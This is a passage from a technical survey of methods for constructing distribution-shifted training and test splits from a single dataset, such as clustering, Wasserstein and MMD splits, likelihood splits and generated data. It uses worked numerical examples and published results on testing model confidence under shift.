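Matsuura and Harada form their clusters with k-means, as do Qu and colleagues. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their centres, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the lowest possible sum.

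Suppose there are four photographs, one for each combination of brightness 0 or 3 and contrast 0 or 2, and k is 2. If the starting centres are the two dark photographs, k-means separates low contrast from high contrast and stops with a sum of squared distances of 9, although separating dark from bright would give 4. Running k-means from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest sum usually fixes this.

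The best division also depends on the units. If the developer measures the same contrast on a finer scale, so that it is 0 or 4, separating the photographs by brightness gives a sum of 16. Separating them by contrast still gives 9, so it is now the best division.

The developer also has to choose k. Minimising the sum doesn't work, because it keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every photograph is its own cluster. The elbow method plots the sum against k and picks the point where the fall slows down. *InSpecLearn4SDL* (2025), a study of conductive polymers, chose five clusters this way, but used them to make the training and test sets alike rather than different. *Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) chooses the k with the highest average silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

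These rules are meant to find natural groups, but a constructed split only needs clusters that differ enough and are large enough to use. Qu and colleagues simply set k to 6. When they trained estimators with 2, 4, 6 and 8 clusters for a depth model on street scenes, AUROC was 0.911, 0.931, 0.933 and 0.933. Matsuura and Harada likewise found no clear relation between the number of clusters and accuracy. The choice of k seems to matter less than the choice of vectors, at least when the clusters are used for training.

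### When clusters follow the classes

A semantic embedding, which many developers would try first, is a vector taken from near the end of a network trained to recognise objects. Such a network places photographs of foxes close together regardless of the lighting, so the clusters may just be the species. If the developer holds out a cluster of wildcats, the estimator never trains on a wildcat, and the held-out cluster tests its response to a new class rather than to new conditions.

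If the clusters partly match the classes, splitting by cluster produces a label shift. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of deer and 80% of everything else, and deer make up 40% of the photographs on one side of the split and 80% on the other. Accuracy is then 87% on the first side and 94% on the second, even if every species looks the same on both.

Clustering each class separately avoids this. *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation* (2025) embeds photographs of moths with a network trained on ImageNet. Within each species, it starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It stops at √N clusters for a species with N images (20 clusters for 400 images), or at five if √N is less than five. It then shuffles the clusters and moves their images into the test set, one cluster at a time, until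 the set is large enough. The last cluster can be split, with only some of its images in the test set.

When each species is clustered separately, the clusters can't divide wildcats from foxes, so they must reflect some other difference, such as pose, background or age. The developer controls how many images of each class go to each side of the split, but not what distinguishes the sides.

Some classes have too few clusters to divide. *GRIMM* (2026), a method for splitting protein sequences, uses existing clusters of related sequences within each class of enzyme. If a class has three clusters, one each goes to training, validation and testing; if it has two, one goes to training and the other to testing. A class with a single cluster can't appear in both training and testing unless the cluster is split, so *GRIMM* keeps 80% of these classes for training and puts the rest in a separate test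 set of classes absent from training. This set had only 420 sequences, compared with 24,617 in the ordinary test set.

*GeNeX* (2026) also splits each class separately, but it represents each image by the softmax probabilities that a classifier gives it. It puts 30% of the data in the training set and 70% in the test set, and repeatedly reassigns images to make the average probabilities of the two sets as different as possible. This would be a poor choice for testing a confidence estimator, because it would sort images by the classifier's own confidence, regardless of the conditions in which they were taken. For example, wildcat photographs that the classifier gives 0.95 for "wildcat" would tend to go in one set and those it gives 0.5 in the other.

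### Choosing which clusters to hold out

The simplest plan is to train on one cluster and test on all of them. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, used it to imitate medical data in which only the patients whom doctors chose to screen have labels. An average over all the clusters mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so in another experiment they graded the shift:

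1. They divided the records into 50 clusters with k-means and took the largest as the training cluster.
2. They ranked the other clusters by their distance from it.
3. They drew 250 training examples from the largest cluster and another 250 to test on familiar inputs.
4. They drew 250 test examples from the 5th, 10th, 15th, 20th, 25th or 30th cluster in the ranking.

Comparing the test sets shows how quickly a method's uncertainty estimates get worse with distance from the training data. The drawback is that the training set is narrow. An estimator trained on one-fiftieth of the variety in the data may fail on the 20th cluster for a reason that wouldn't apply to an estimator trained on all the other clusters.

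Nodet and colleagues produce a milder shift by thinning clusters instead of removing them. They run k-means within each class, sort the clusters by size and keep only one in every ρ examples from the smaller half of the clusters. Suppose the deer photographs form clusters of 500, 300, 150 and 50. With ρ = 10, the last two shrink to 15 and 5, and their combined share of the deer photographs falls from 20% to 2.4%.

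Thinning leaves the support of the data unchanged, so a developer who knew which photographs came from the thinned clusters could give each a weight of 10 and recover the original proportions, though the effective sample size would be only about 357. Nodet and colleagues acknowledge that their method only makes some groups rarer and adds no inputs from unfamiliar regions. Thinning can also change the class shares, because one class may have more of its examples in small clusters than another. A developer who wants the shares to stay fixed has to restore them afterwards.

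Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, hold out whole clusters while requiring a test set of 10% of the data with the same class shares as the training set. Their SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT treats this as an arithmetic puzzle. Suppose 600 deer and 400 foxes form four clusters:

| Cluster | Deer | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 30 |
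| C | 60 | 5 |
| D | 480 | 355 |

The test set needs 60 deer and 40 foxes. Cluster C has the right number of deer but far too few foxes, while A and B together match both targets exactly. The method repeats the search for every k from 3 to 50 and keeps the solution closest to the target, preferring a smaller k. If no combination matches exactly, it adds the missing examples from another randomly chosen cluster. A and B may be far apart, so the test set can consist of several unrelated groups of examples.

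CLOSEST-SPLIT holds out a single region instead. It starts with the cluster whose centre is farthest from all the others, or the next farthest if that one is too big for the test set. It then adds the nearest clusters while they fit, and fills the remaining places with the individual examples closest to the centre of a cluster already in the test set. It also tries every k from 3 to 50 and keeps the one that needs the fewest individual additions. Züfle and colleagues say both methods require equal class shares, although their steps for CLOSEST-SPLIT mention only size.

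### The hate-speech experiments

Züfle and colleagues tested both splits on two collections of social media posts. One has 22,317 Reddit comments labelled as hateful or not, and the other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They fine-tuned four language models to predict these labels and clustered each model's final-layer representations of the posts. They then trained the models again on one side of each split and tested them on the other.

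All four models had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 82% for hateful posts on random splits of the Reddit data. On CLOSEST-SPLIT, it was mostly between 0 and 25%. On HateXplain, scores fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also lowered the scores, but the size of the drop varied widely with the random seed of the clustering.

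A poor training set could have caused this, so Züfle and colleagues also tested the HateXplain models on posts they had set aside at random beforehand. The models did about as well on these posts as models trained on a random split. The training set was therefore good enough to learn the task from, and the difficulty came from the posts held out by clustering.

It is less clear that those posts were a new kind of input. In a two-dimensional plot of one model's representations, the test set was a pocket of mixed examples between the normal posts and the hateful ones, where the model has trouble classifying posts. Representations from models without fine-tuning did not produce splits as hard as these, which also suggests that the clusters reflected difficulty more than topic or wording.

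Züfle and colleagues looked for a simple property that would explain the drop. On Reddit, the only significant correlation was with the number of hate-keyword categories that were under-represented in training (0.47). On HateXplain, the strongest correlation was with word overlap between the training and test sets (−0.51). So a developer who uses CLOSEST-SPLIT can't easily say what has shifted, or whether the same shift could happen in practice. Züfle and colleagues advise against treating their splits as representative of real use, and expect results on them to underestimate real performance.

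Splitting the dataset by difficulty mostly changes the task model's error rate. A confidence estimator whose scores average 0.8 will look badly overconfident if the task model gets only 30% of the held-out examples right, even if those examples look no different to a person from the training examples. Such a split does supply plenty of errors, which are scarce elsewhere, but it is little help in predicting how the estimator will perform on images from new cameras.

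### Unstable, tiny and borrowed clusters

If the clusters change with the random seed, the test result changes too, so a result from a single seed of SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT may be due to chance. Züfle and colleagues clustered with three seeds and averaged the results. They got the most consistent results when they compressed the representations to a few dozen numbers.

Clusters can also change because the network that produces the vectors is still learning. Matsuura and Harada, like Qu and colleagues, repeat the clustering at every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. In Matsuura and Harada's experiment, the cluster assignments became more stable as training went on, and repeating the clustering gave 74.4% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for keeping the first clustering.

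Small clusters are a particular problem for confidence estimation because they may contain almost no errors. At 99.5% accuracy, a cluster of 200 photographs has one error on average. An AUROC computed on a cluster with one error depends on the rank of a single photograph, and with no errors it is undefined. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library that includes both of Züfle and colleagues' splits and a version of k-means that balances the sizes and class shares of the clusters. Balancing can make it harder to isolate rare conditions, because the ones a developer most wants to isolate may form small clusters. Matsuura and Harada keep the sizes unequal and give the examples in small clusters more weight in training.

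The vectors often come from the model under test, which causes two further problems. If the classifier's features are nearly the same for a clean lens and a slightly dirty one, clustering them will not separate the two, even if the dirt causes errors. The split is also harder for the model that supplied the features. Züfle and colleagues found that a split made with one language model was also difficult for the other three, but slightly less so. Splitting the data with features from one confidence estimator could therefore put it at a disadvantage in a comparison with others.

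A related problem arises in Qu and colleagues' depth experiments, where the estimator receives the task model's finished depth map as well as the image. Its features, and therefore the clusters, can reflect that prediction. Taking the vectors from a separate network avoids these problems, and using only its early layers makes the clusters more likely to differ in style.

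## Other ways to produce a shift from one dataset

Clustering is one case of a more general way to construct a split, which *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes with two functions. A characterisation function c describes each example with a number, a category or a vector. A splitting function f compares these descriptions across the whole dataset and assigns each example to the training or test side. For the reserve, c could measure the brightness of each photograph and f could send the darkest 15% to the test side.

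Navarro and colleagues study models that predict how road users near a self-driving car will move. They applied three pairs of functions to the same 45,000 or so traffic scenes:

- c counts the road users that don't affect the car's behaviour, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the most of them.
- c scores how relevant a scene is to the car's safety, and f holds out the top 15%.
- c converts the road map into a vector, and f clusters the vectors and holds out the clusters with the highest silhouette scores.

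The third pair held out mostly fast, straight roads and left the complicated junctions for training, so a test set can differ from the training data and still look simpler. The held-out scenes also depend heavily on c. The first two test sets overlapped by only 1%.

Every split reuses the same data, so format and quality stay fixed, but other things can vary besides the induced shift. Navarro and colleagues' conclusion that only the shift varies is a little too strong. Their first pair also deletes the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, which alters the inputs. Selecting on one property also usually changes others. For example, holding out night photographs removed most of the foxes.

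### Recorded attributes

The simplest c returns a record that came with the data, such as the date, place, device or author, and f holds out all examples with certain values of that record. This gives a natural shift, one that arose in the world rather than from altering the data. In iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the test set has photographs from cameras absent from training. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, holds out hospitals in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues used both datasets to test confidence scores.

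A developer whose dataset records an attribute such as the camera, and who expects new values of that attribute, should probably start by splitting on it. Because each camera stands in one place, a split by camera usually changes the background too, and perhaps the mix of animals. The split therefore suits a reserve that will put new cameras in new places, but not one that will replace its old cameras where they stand.

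Another option is to split the data by date, training on older examples and testing on newer ones. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) held back the last day of a collection of tweets, and the year 2004 from news headlines dating back to 1994. They found that "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in the headlines over the years, a change few developers would have thought to simulate. The drawback is that many things change together over time, so a bad result doesn't show which change caused it.

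Chemists use time splits too, along with scaffold splits, which keep molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the split. But Larson and Shah point out that molecules with different cores are often similar anyway, so some chemists now recommend clustering.

Keeping recorded groups whole, like keeping clusters whole, prevents near-duplicates, such as ten photos from one camera burst, from ending up on both sides of the split. Larson and Shah found near-duplicates in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 sound clips, many of them excerpts from the same recording. Keeping only one clip per recording left 1,297 clips.

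### Class hierarchies

Some datasets have no useful record but have finer labels than the task needs. Suppose the rangers noted whether each deer was a red, roe or fallow deer, while the classifier only has to output "deer". The developer can train on red and roe deer and test on fallow deer. The correct answer is still "deer", unlike in the wolf example, where no available answer was right.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) creates a shift within ImageNet by grouping its classes into superclasses, then randomly assigning the subclasses of each superclass to either training or testing. Its Living17 benchmark has 17 superclasses of living things, such as "ape" and "bear", with four subclasses each. Entity30 has 30 superclasses, such as "fruit" and "carnivore", with eight subclasses each. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses Living17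 with 39,780 images for training, 4,420 for validation and 1,700 for testing, or 100 test images per superclass.

Choosing the groups takes most of the work. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" and has a branch for dogs 25 times as large as the one for cats. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that members of a group look alike and groups at the same level are about equally specific. They also checked that people could still sort the unseen subclasses. The effort grows with the number of classes, not the number of images, so a developer could do the same for many other datasets. Each class needs at least two subclasses, so that one can be held out while the model trains on another.

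The severity depends on how much f removes and from where. Jaeger and colleagues held out one random class from each superclass of CIFAR-100, which leaves four out of five for training. Random choices can also produce very little shift, as Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, found. They study image retrieval, where the test classes are always new, and measured the difference between two sets of images with the Fréchet distance. This treats the vectors of each set as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

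$$d = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Two sets with means of 4 and 7 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 are therefore 9 + 1 = 10 apart.

The usual split of a standard collection of car photographs puts different car models in the training and test sets. The distance between the two sets was 8.6, compared with 2.3 for a random split of the same classes. Milbich and colleagues could construct splits with distances above 200.

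One paper produced shifts by repeatedly swapping whole classes between the training and test sets. Each swap moved a training class whose mean was far from the training mean but close to the test mean, and a test class for which the reverse was true. When swapping no longer increased the shift, the classes closest to the other set were deleted, while at least half of the data was kept. Stopping at different points gave eight or nine splits per dataset, ranging from nearly random to severely shifted. A developer testing a classifier could swap subclasses within each class in the same way to see at what distance the confidence scores start to fail.

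### Sentence length and likelihood

For text, c can count words. Søgaard and colleagues chose a length threshold that put about 10% of the sentences in the test set, so every test sentence was longer than every training sentence. This split makes sense if users will later write longer inputs. Søgaard and colleagues also tried holding out sentences that contain the rarest words.

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, use a language model to find unusual examples. Their c is the log-likelihood that the model GPT-2 gives to a text with tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1,\dots,x_T$:

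$$s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

GPT-2 can score the examples, and the lowest-scoring ones become the test set. The model is either given a short prompt that describes the task, without fine-tuning, or fine-tuned on the dataset. For fine-tuning, Godbole and Jia divide the data into three parts and score each part with a model trained on the other two, so that no model scores its own training examples.

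Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens tends to give longer texts lower scores. Four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each score 4 × ln 0.1 = −9.2, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each score −12.0. The longer text therefore counts as more unusual, although each of its tokens is easier to predict. Godbole and Jia found that averaging over the tokens overcorrected and filled the test set with short examples. Instead, they group texts of equal length and hold out the lowest-scoring share of each group.

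They also tried to keep the test fair. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, they split the examples for each label separately to keep the labels balanced. For SPIDER, where a model translates questions into database queries, they swapped examples until every function name in the test queries also appeared in training.

Such a split changes several things at once. The held-out SPIDER questions had more rare words and more complicated grammar. With the prompted GPT-2, 25% of them needed a query rated "extra hard", compared with 16% in a random split, even though GPT-2 wasn't given the queries. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that the properties they measured don't fully explain why the splits are difficult. Replacing the medium-sized GPT-2 with the large one changed 10% to 16% of the test set, so the choice of language model also matters somewhat.

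All the examples still come from one collection process, so Godbole and Jia don't regard any of them as truly out-of-distribution. A likelihood split therefore suits a developer who expects the same kind of users to phrase things in less common ways. It provides little evidence about how a model would handle a new subject or a new group of users.

### Algorithms that maximise the difference

A developer with no particular change in mind can use an f that searches for two sides that differ as much as possible. The description c is then usually a general-purpose vector from a neural network, and the methods vary mainly in how they define that difference.

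Søgaard and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which the examples of one set would have to move to match the other set. If three training photographs have a brightness of 1, 2 and 3 and three test photographs have 4, 6 and 8, the cheapest moves are 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8, so the distance is 4. Finding the split with the largest distance is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Søgaard and colleagues approximate it:

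1. They build a ball tree, an index for finding an example's nearest neighbours quickly.
2. They pick a random example as the centre.
3. They make its k nearest neighbours the test set and use the rest for training and validation.
4. They repeat this and average the results over five runs.

The test set is a compact group of similar examples, but no step checks how far this group is from the training data. If the centre is in the middle of a crowded region, similar training examples will surround the test examples and the shift may be mild, so the repeats are important. CLOSEST-SPLIT avoids this problem by starting from the most remote cluster.

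Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. Let the kernel $k(x,y)$ be a function that is large when x and y are alike. For two sets A and B,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{AA} + \overline{k}_{BB} - 2\,\overline{k}_{AB}$$

where each term is the average of k over pairs from the sets named. This is the squared distance between the means of the two sets after the kernel has mapped every example to a new vector. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, showed that finding the split with the largest MMD reduces to k-means clustering of those new vectors. For sets of fixed sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$, the sum of squared distances from the overall mean doesn't depend on the split, and it has two parts:

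$$\text{total} = \text{sum within the sets} + \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

K-means lowers the sum within the sets, so it must raise the MMD. For example, if the vectors for the four photographs contain only brightness (0 or 3) and contrast (0 or 2), the total is 13. Separating the photographs by brightness leaves 4 within the sets and gives a squared MMD of 9, while separating them by contrast leaves 9 within the sets and gives a squared MMD of 4.

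Napoli and White constrain the size and class shares of the two sides of the split using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such limits. They designed the split for choosing between models, and it doesn't require a record of where the data came from. It is a good option when unrecorded conditions are likely to change but the mix of classes isn't.

Low-density splits hold out the examples that have few close neighbours. Unlike a pocket around one centre, these examples can be scattered throughout the data, such as a deer in thick fog, a fox with its face against the lens, or a picture taken as the flash failed. These splits suit a reserve that expects occasional odd photographs rather than a lasting change. Damaged files and wrong labels may also end up in the test set, so a developer should look through it first.

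Graph-cut methods join each pair of similar examples with an edge weighted by their similarity, then divide the graph so that the severed edges have the smallest total weight. The basic version may separate only one loosely connected example from the rest. Suppose edges of weight 5 join photographs A, B and C to one another, and another edge of weight 5 joins D to E. An edge of weight 2 joins C to D, and an edge of weight 1 joins a sixth photograph, F, to A. The minimum cut severs only the edge between A and F, which leaves F on its own.

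A normalised cut divides the weight of the cut edges by the total edge weight attached to each side and adds the two results. Removing F now gives 1/1 + 1/45 = 1.02, while separating D and E from the rest gives 2/12 + 2/34 = 0.23, so minimising the normalised cut finds the two natural groups.

A graph cut can split the data by a property that the developer never considered. On a set of film-review sentences, Larson and Shah's graph cut produced a training set averaging 7.2 words per sentence and a test set averaging 15.3. A length threshold would have produced a similar split more transparently.

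### Testing on the minority label

The methods above mostly choose by the input. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, choose by how the label relates to the input. They cluster the examples and find the most common label in each cluster. Training then uses only examples with that label, and testing uses only the others. Suppose the photographs form two clusters:

| Cluster | Deer | Foxes |
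|---|---|---|
| Meadow by day | 90 | 10 |
| Wood by night | 20 | 80 |

The training set gets the 90 meadow deer and 80 wood foxes, and the test set gets the 10 meadow foxes and 20 wood deer. The background therefore predicts the animal perfectly in training but always predicts the wrong one in testing. A classifier that relies on the background will make confident mistakes, and the test shows whether the confidence estimator has learned the same shortcut. However, the training set is poorly suited to training that estimator, because if the classifier gets every training example right, the estimator has no errors to learn from.

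Reif and Schwartz found that ordinary clustering tended to produce clusters with a single label, and therefore no minority examples. To get more mixed clusters, they trained a new network to predict the cluster assignments, then clustered its representations. This left 79% of the training examples in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and 82% in QQP, a collection of question pairs. They kept the original training and test split and discarded test examples with their cluster's common label, so the final test set was small. Larson and Shah's version starts with the minority examples and adds their nearest neighbours until the test set is large enough.

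Reif and Schwartz also tried two other ways to choose the test examples. One picks examples whose true label received a low average probability from a model during training. The other does the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as one sentence of a pair. Selecting by a model's own probabilities is risky for testing confidence, for the same reason as in *GeNeX*. Wrong labels are also a problem in all three versions. If a ranger mislabelled a deer as a fox, the image will probably be a minority example in its cluster, and the test will count the correct prediction, "deer", as an error.

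### The Splytters catalogue

Larson and Shah's Splytters library, from November 2026, provides most of these methods through one interface. The developer supplies vectors, and sometimes labels or groups, and gets back two lists of examples. Fourteen of its 31 splitters make the two lists differ, including the cluster, Wasserstein, MMD, density, graph-cut and minority-label splits. Eight make the test set resemble the training set, for instance by keeping each test example's nearest neighbour in training. Six try to match the two distributions. Of the other three, one splits at random, one splits by recorded group, and one keeps near-duplicates together.

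The library also has 50 sorters, which rank examples by a single property such as the brightness of an image, the tempo of a recording or the likelihood of a text. In Navarro and colleagues' terms, a sorter is a ready-made c, and holding out the top of the ranking is the f. If a developer knows what will change, a sorter is often better than searching for the largest difference, because it is clear what the split varies.

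With so many ways to split a dataset, it is easy to pick one that gives the desired result. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting results on a random split as well, along with the settings and random seeds.

### Generating shifted test data

All the methods so far need enough real examples of the condition they hold out. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate more. Their method, 3S Testing, is mainly for tables of data such as patient records. It trains a conditional generative model, which learns to fill in the remaining columns of a record when given some of them. The developer then:

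1. chooses the columns $X_c$ whose distribution will change, such as age
2. draws new values for them from the shifted distribution
3. generates the other columns, including the true label, from those values
4. runs the task model on the generated records and scores it.

Step 3 assumes that the other columns depend on $X_c$ in the same way as before. The result is a covariate shift if $X_c$ contains all the inputs, and a label shift if it contains only the label.

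A developer who doesn't know how the data will change can try shifts of different sizes. For a yes-or-no column, van Breugel and colleagues change the log-odds by a fixed amount. If 10% of records have a "yes", the log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and adding 2 raises the share to 45%. Reweighting the real records would give the same shift, but if few of them have a "yes", the effective sample size would be small. The generator can use patterns from the whole dataset to create synthetic records where real ones are scarce.

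In one experiment, van Breugel and colleagues trained prediction models and a generator on data from American cancer patients, then estimated how well the models would do on British ones. To build the test data, they took the values of some columns from the British data and generated the rest. The estimates were off by 0.023 on average over seven kinds of model, compared with 0.258 for a plain test on American patients and 0.180 for resampling the Americans to match the British. The method required some information about British patients, which a developer with one dataset would have to find elsewhere.

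Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator adds no new information. It interpolates between real records, which helps if the patterns it has learned also hold where records are scarce. It is still limited to the support of the data, so if the records stop at age 80, it can't show how a disease progresses in patients over 90. Generating a million records makes the random error tiny but doesn't reduce any error in the generator itself.

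One approach trains several generators from different random starting points and uses the disagreement between their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. This helps detect unstable training, but all the generators learn from the same records, so they can agree and still be wrong. The estimates should also be treated with caution when the shift is large or a group has only a handful of records.

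Confidence tests are especially sensitive to errors in the generated labels. Suppose that in a two-class task, the task model is right on 95% of real records and the generator mislabels 5% of its records at random. The measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and a perfectly calibrated estimator looks overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

### Matching the method to the expected change

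| Expected change in use | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras, hospitals or authors | Hold out whole values of the recorded attribute | Place, device and class mix may change together |
| Gradual drift | Train on earlier data, test on the latest | The cause of a failure is hard to isolate |
| New varieties of known classes | Hold out subclasses | Each class needs at least two |
| New conditions that nobody recorded | Style clusters, or an MMD split with fixed class shares | The result depends on the vectors |
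| Longer texts | Length threshold | Longer texts may also be harder in other ways |
| Unusual wording from similar users | Likelihood split within groups of equal length | Doesn't imitate a new subject |
| Occasional odd inputs | Low-density split | May collect damaged or mislabelled examples |
| A background stops going with its usual class | Minority-label split | Small test set, sensitive to wrong labels |
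| Known groups become more common | Reweighting, or generated data if the groups are small | Relations within each group must stay the same |
| No particular expectation | Several Wasserstein pockets, plus a random split | Some pockets may barely differ from the training data |
| Inputs unlike anything in the dataset | None of these; collect new labelled data | An estimate from the old data rests on assumptions it can't check |

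## Checking that a constructed split resembles a real shift

A developer who has held out part of a dataset needs to check whether the split resembles a shift that could really happen. The first check is whether the two parts differ, which requires only inputs. The second is whether the difference makes the predictions or confidence scores worse, which also requires labels. The third is whether results on the held-out part match results on new data, which requires labelled data from outside the split.

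### Do the parts differ?

The most direct check is to train a classifier to tell the two sides of the split apart. The developer replaces each photograph's animal label with "training" or "test", according to its side of the split, and measures how well a new classifier predicts these labels. The developer has to score the classifier on photographs it hasn't trained on, because a large network could memorise the sides of even a random split. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes cross-fitting, which cuts the data into folds and scores each fold with a classifier trained on the others.

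The proxy A-distance turns the classifier's error rate ε into a distance:

$$d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

With equal numbers from each side, guessing gives ε = 0.5 and a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. Søgaard and colleagues report that a linear classifier that saw only the common words in a text could tell two sections of the same newspaper corpus apart with 64% accuracy. If the sections were equally large, that is a distance of 2(1 − 0.72) = 0.56. The classifier could tell the corpus from articles by the Xinhua news agency with 69% accuracy, a distance of 0.76. Although this distance is only slightly larger, a part-of-speech tagger made nearly twice as many errors, relative to guessing, on the Xinhua articles as on random test sentences.

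The two sides need equal numbers of photographs. If only 10% of the photographs are on the test side, a classifier that always answers "training" has an error rate of 10%, and the formula gives 1.6 even for a random split.

The proxy A-distance also stops being informative when the parts are far apart, because it can barely increase once the classifier is nearly always right. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) use it in *SIMSHIFT*, a benchmark of simulated industrial processes for which they constructed easy, medium and hard shifts. They measured it on the simulated outputs, because a difference in the input settings can be a poor guide to difficulty. For sheet metal forming, the distance rises from 0.622 for the easy shift to 0.929 for the medium and 1.123 for the hard. For hot rolling, the corresponding distances are 1.470, 1.765 and 1.787, so the medium and hard shifts look almost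 the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no extra classifier, but its value depends on the kernel. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that a linear kernel compares only the means. Suppose two training photographs have brightness values of 2 and 4, and two test photographs have values of 0 and 6. Both means are 3, so the MMD with a linear kernel is 0. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/8}$ gives average similarities of 0.80 within the training pair, 0.51 within the test pair and 0.37 between the pairs, so the squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57.

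With a much narrower Gaussian, each photograph would be similar only to itself, and the squared MMD would be 1 however the developer paired these four photographs. The sample formula in *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (2024) leaves out each example's comparison with itself, but with such a narrow kernel it gives 0 for every split. Combining Gaussians of several widths makes the result less sensitive to the choice of width. A single MMD value is hard to interpret on its own, so it also helps to compute the MMD for a few hundred random splits of the same sizes for comparison.

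Neither measure shows whether the difference affects the task model. If each camera prints its maker's logo in the corner of its images, a classifier can tell two makes apart perfectly, but the logo may not change how well the wildlife classifier recognises a fox.

### Does the difference hurt?

Larson and Shah measured how much eight of the splitters in their library lower performance. For text classification, they turned each text into a vector with a fixed sentence encoder and trained a linear classifier on 70% of the examples. They compared its balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, with that on a random split, averaging over ten seeds. The table gives the drop in percentage points for some of the splits. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, SST-2 contains the film-review sentences from the previous section, and CLINC-150 contains requests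 to a digital assistant.

| Test set | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a graph cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Examples farthest from the centre | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Split with the largest MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Random within each class (control) | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

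The graph cut caused the largest accuracy drop of all on TREC but none on SST-2, where it put short sentences on one side and long ones on the other. A classifier could tell the two sides of the SST-2 split apart with an AUROC of 0.995, yet the task model was about equally accurate on both. The MMD splits show even more clearly that a large difference between the sides need not lower accuracy much. They are built by searching for the largest difference by one of the standard measures, yet accuracy dropped by at most 5 points on these datasets.

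The harm also depends on the task. When the model had to find names in text, the graph cut lowered its F1 score by only 1.0 point, while holding out clusters lowered it by 11.6. Larson and Shah also fine-tuned two large networks on 400,000 scanned documents, and two of the hard splits lowered their scores by 11.9 to 24.3 points, so the effect isn't limited to simple classifiers on fixed vectors. Testing on the most typical documents instead raised balanced accuracy by 2.1 and 4.1 points, so a test set can differ from the training set by being easier.

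Some drops in measured performance come from the choice of metric. Larson and Shah used a graph cut to split a dataset of face photographs, and the resulting test sets had a narrower range of ages than random ones. The rank correlation between true and predicted age fell by 46.8 points, but rank correlation tends to fall when the true values are closer together, so they reported the mean error instead.

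AUROC has the same weakness as a measure of confidence. The estimator in the meadow and wood example gives each photograph the classifier's accuracy in that habitat, 0.95 or 0.65. On an equal mixture of the two habitats, its AUROC is 0.73. On the wood photographs alone, every score is 0.65, so all pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The estimator hasn't changed and is still perfectly calibrated, but a developer who holds out the wood photographs could easily mistake the drop in AUROC for a failure under shift.

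### Does the split predict results on new data?

Søgaard and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks. They took three kinds of split (random splits, splits that hold out the longest sentences, and the approximate Wasserstein splits) and compared them with new samples that users would expect the model to handle. For example, they tested the part-of-speech tagger on Xinhua articles after training it on the Wall Street Journal, and the emoji predictor on tweets from a later day.

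Most of the scores below are error reductions, the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removes. If the baseline is right 50% of the time, an error reduction of 0.808 means an accuracy of 90.4%, and 0.450 means 72.5%.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Wasserstein | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
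| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
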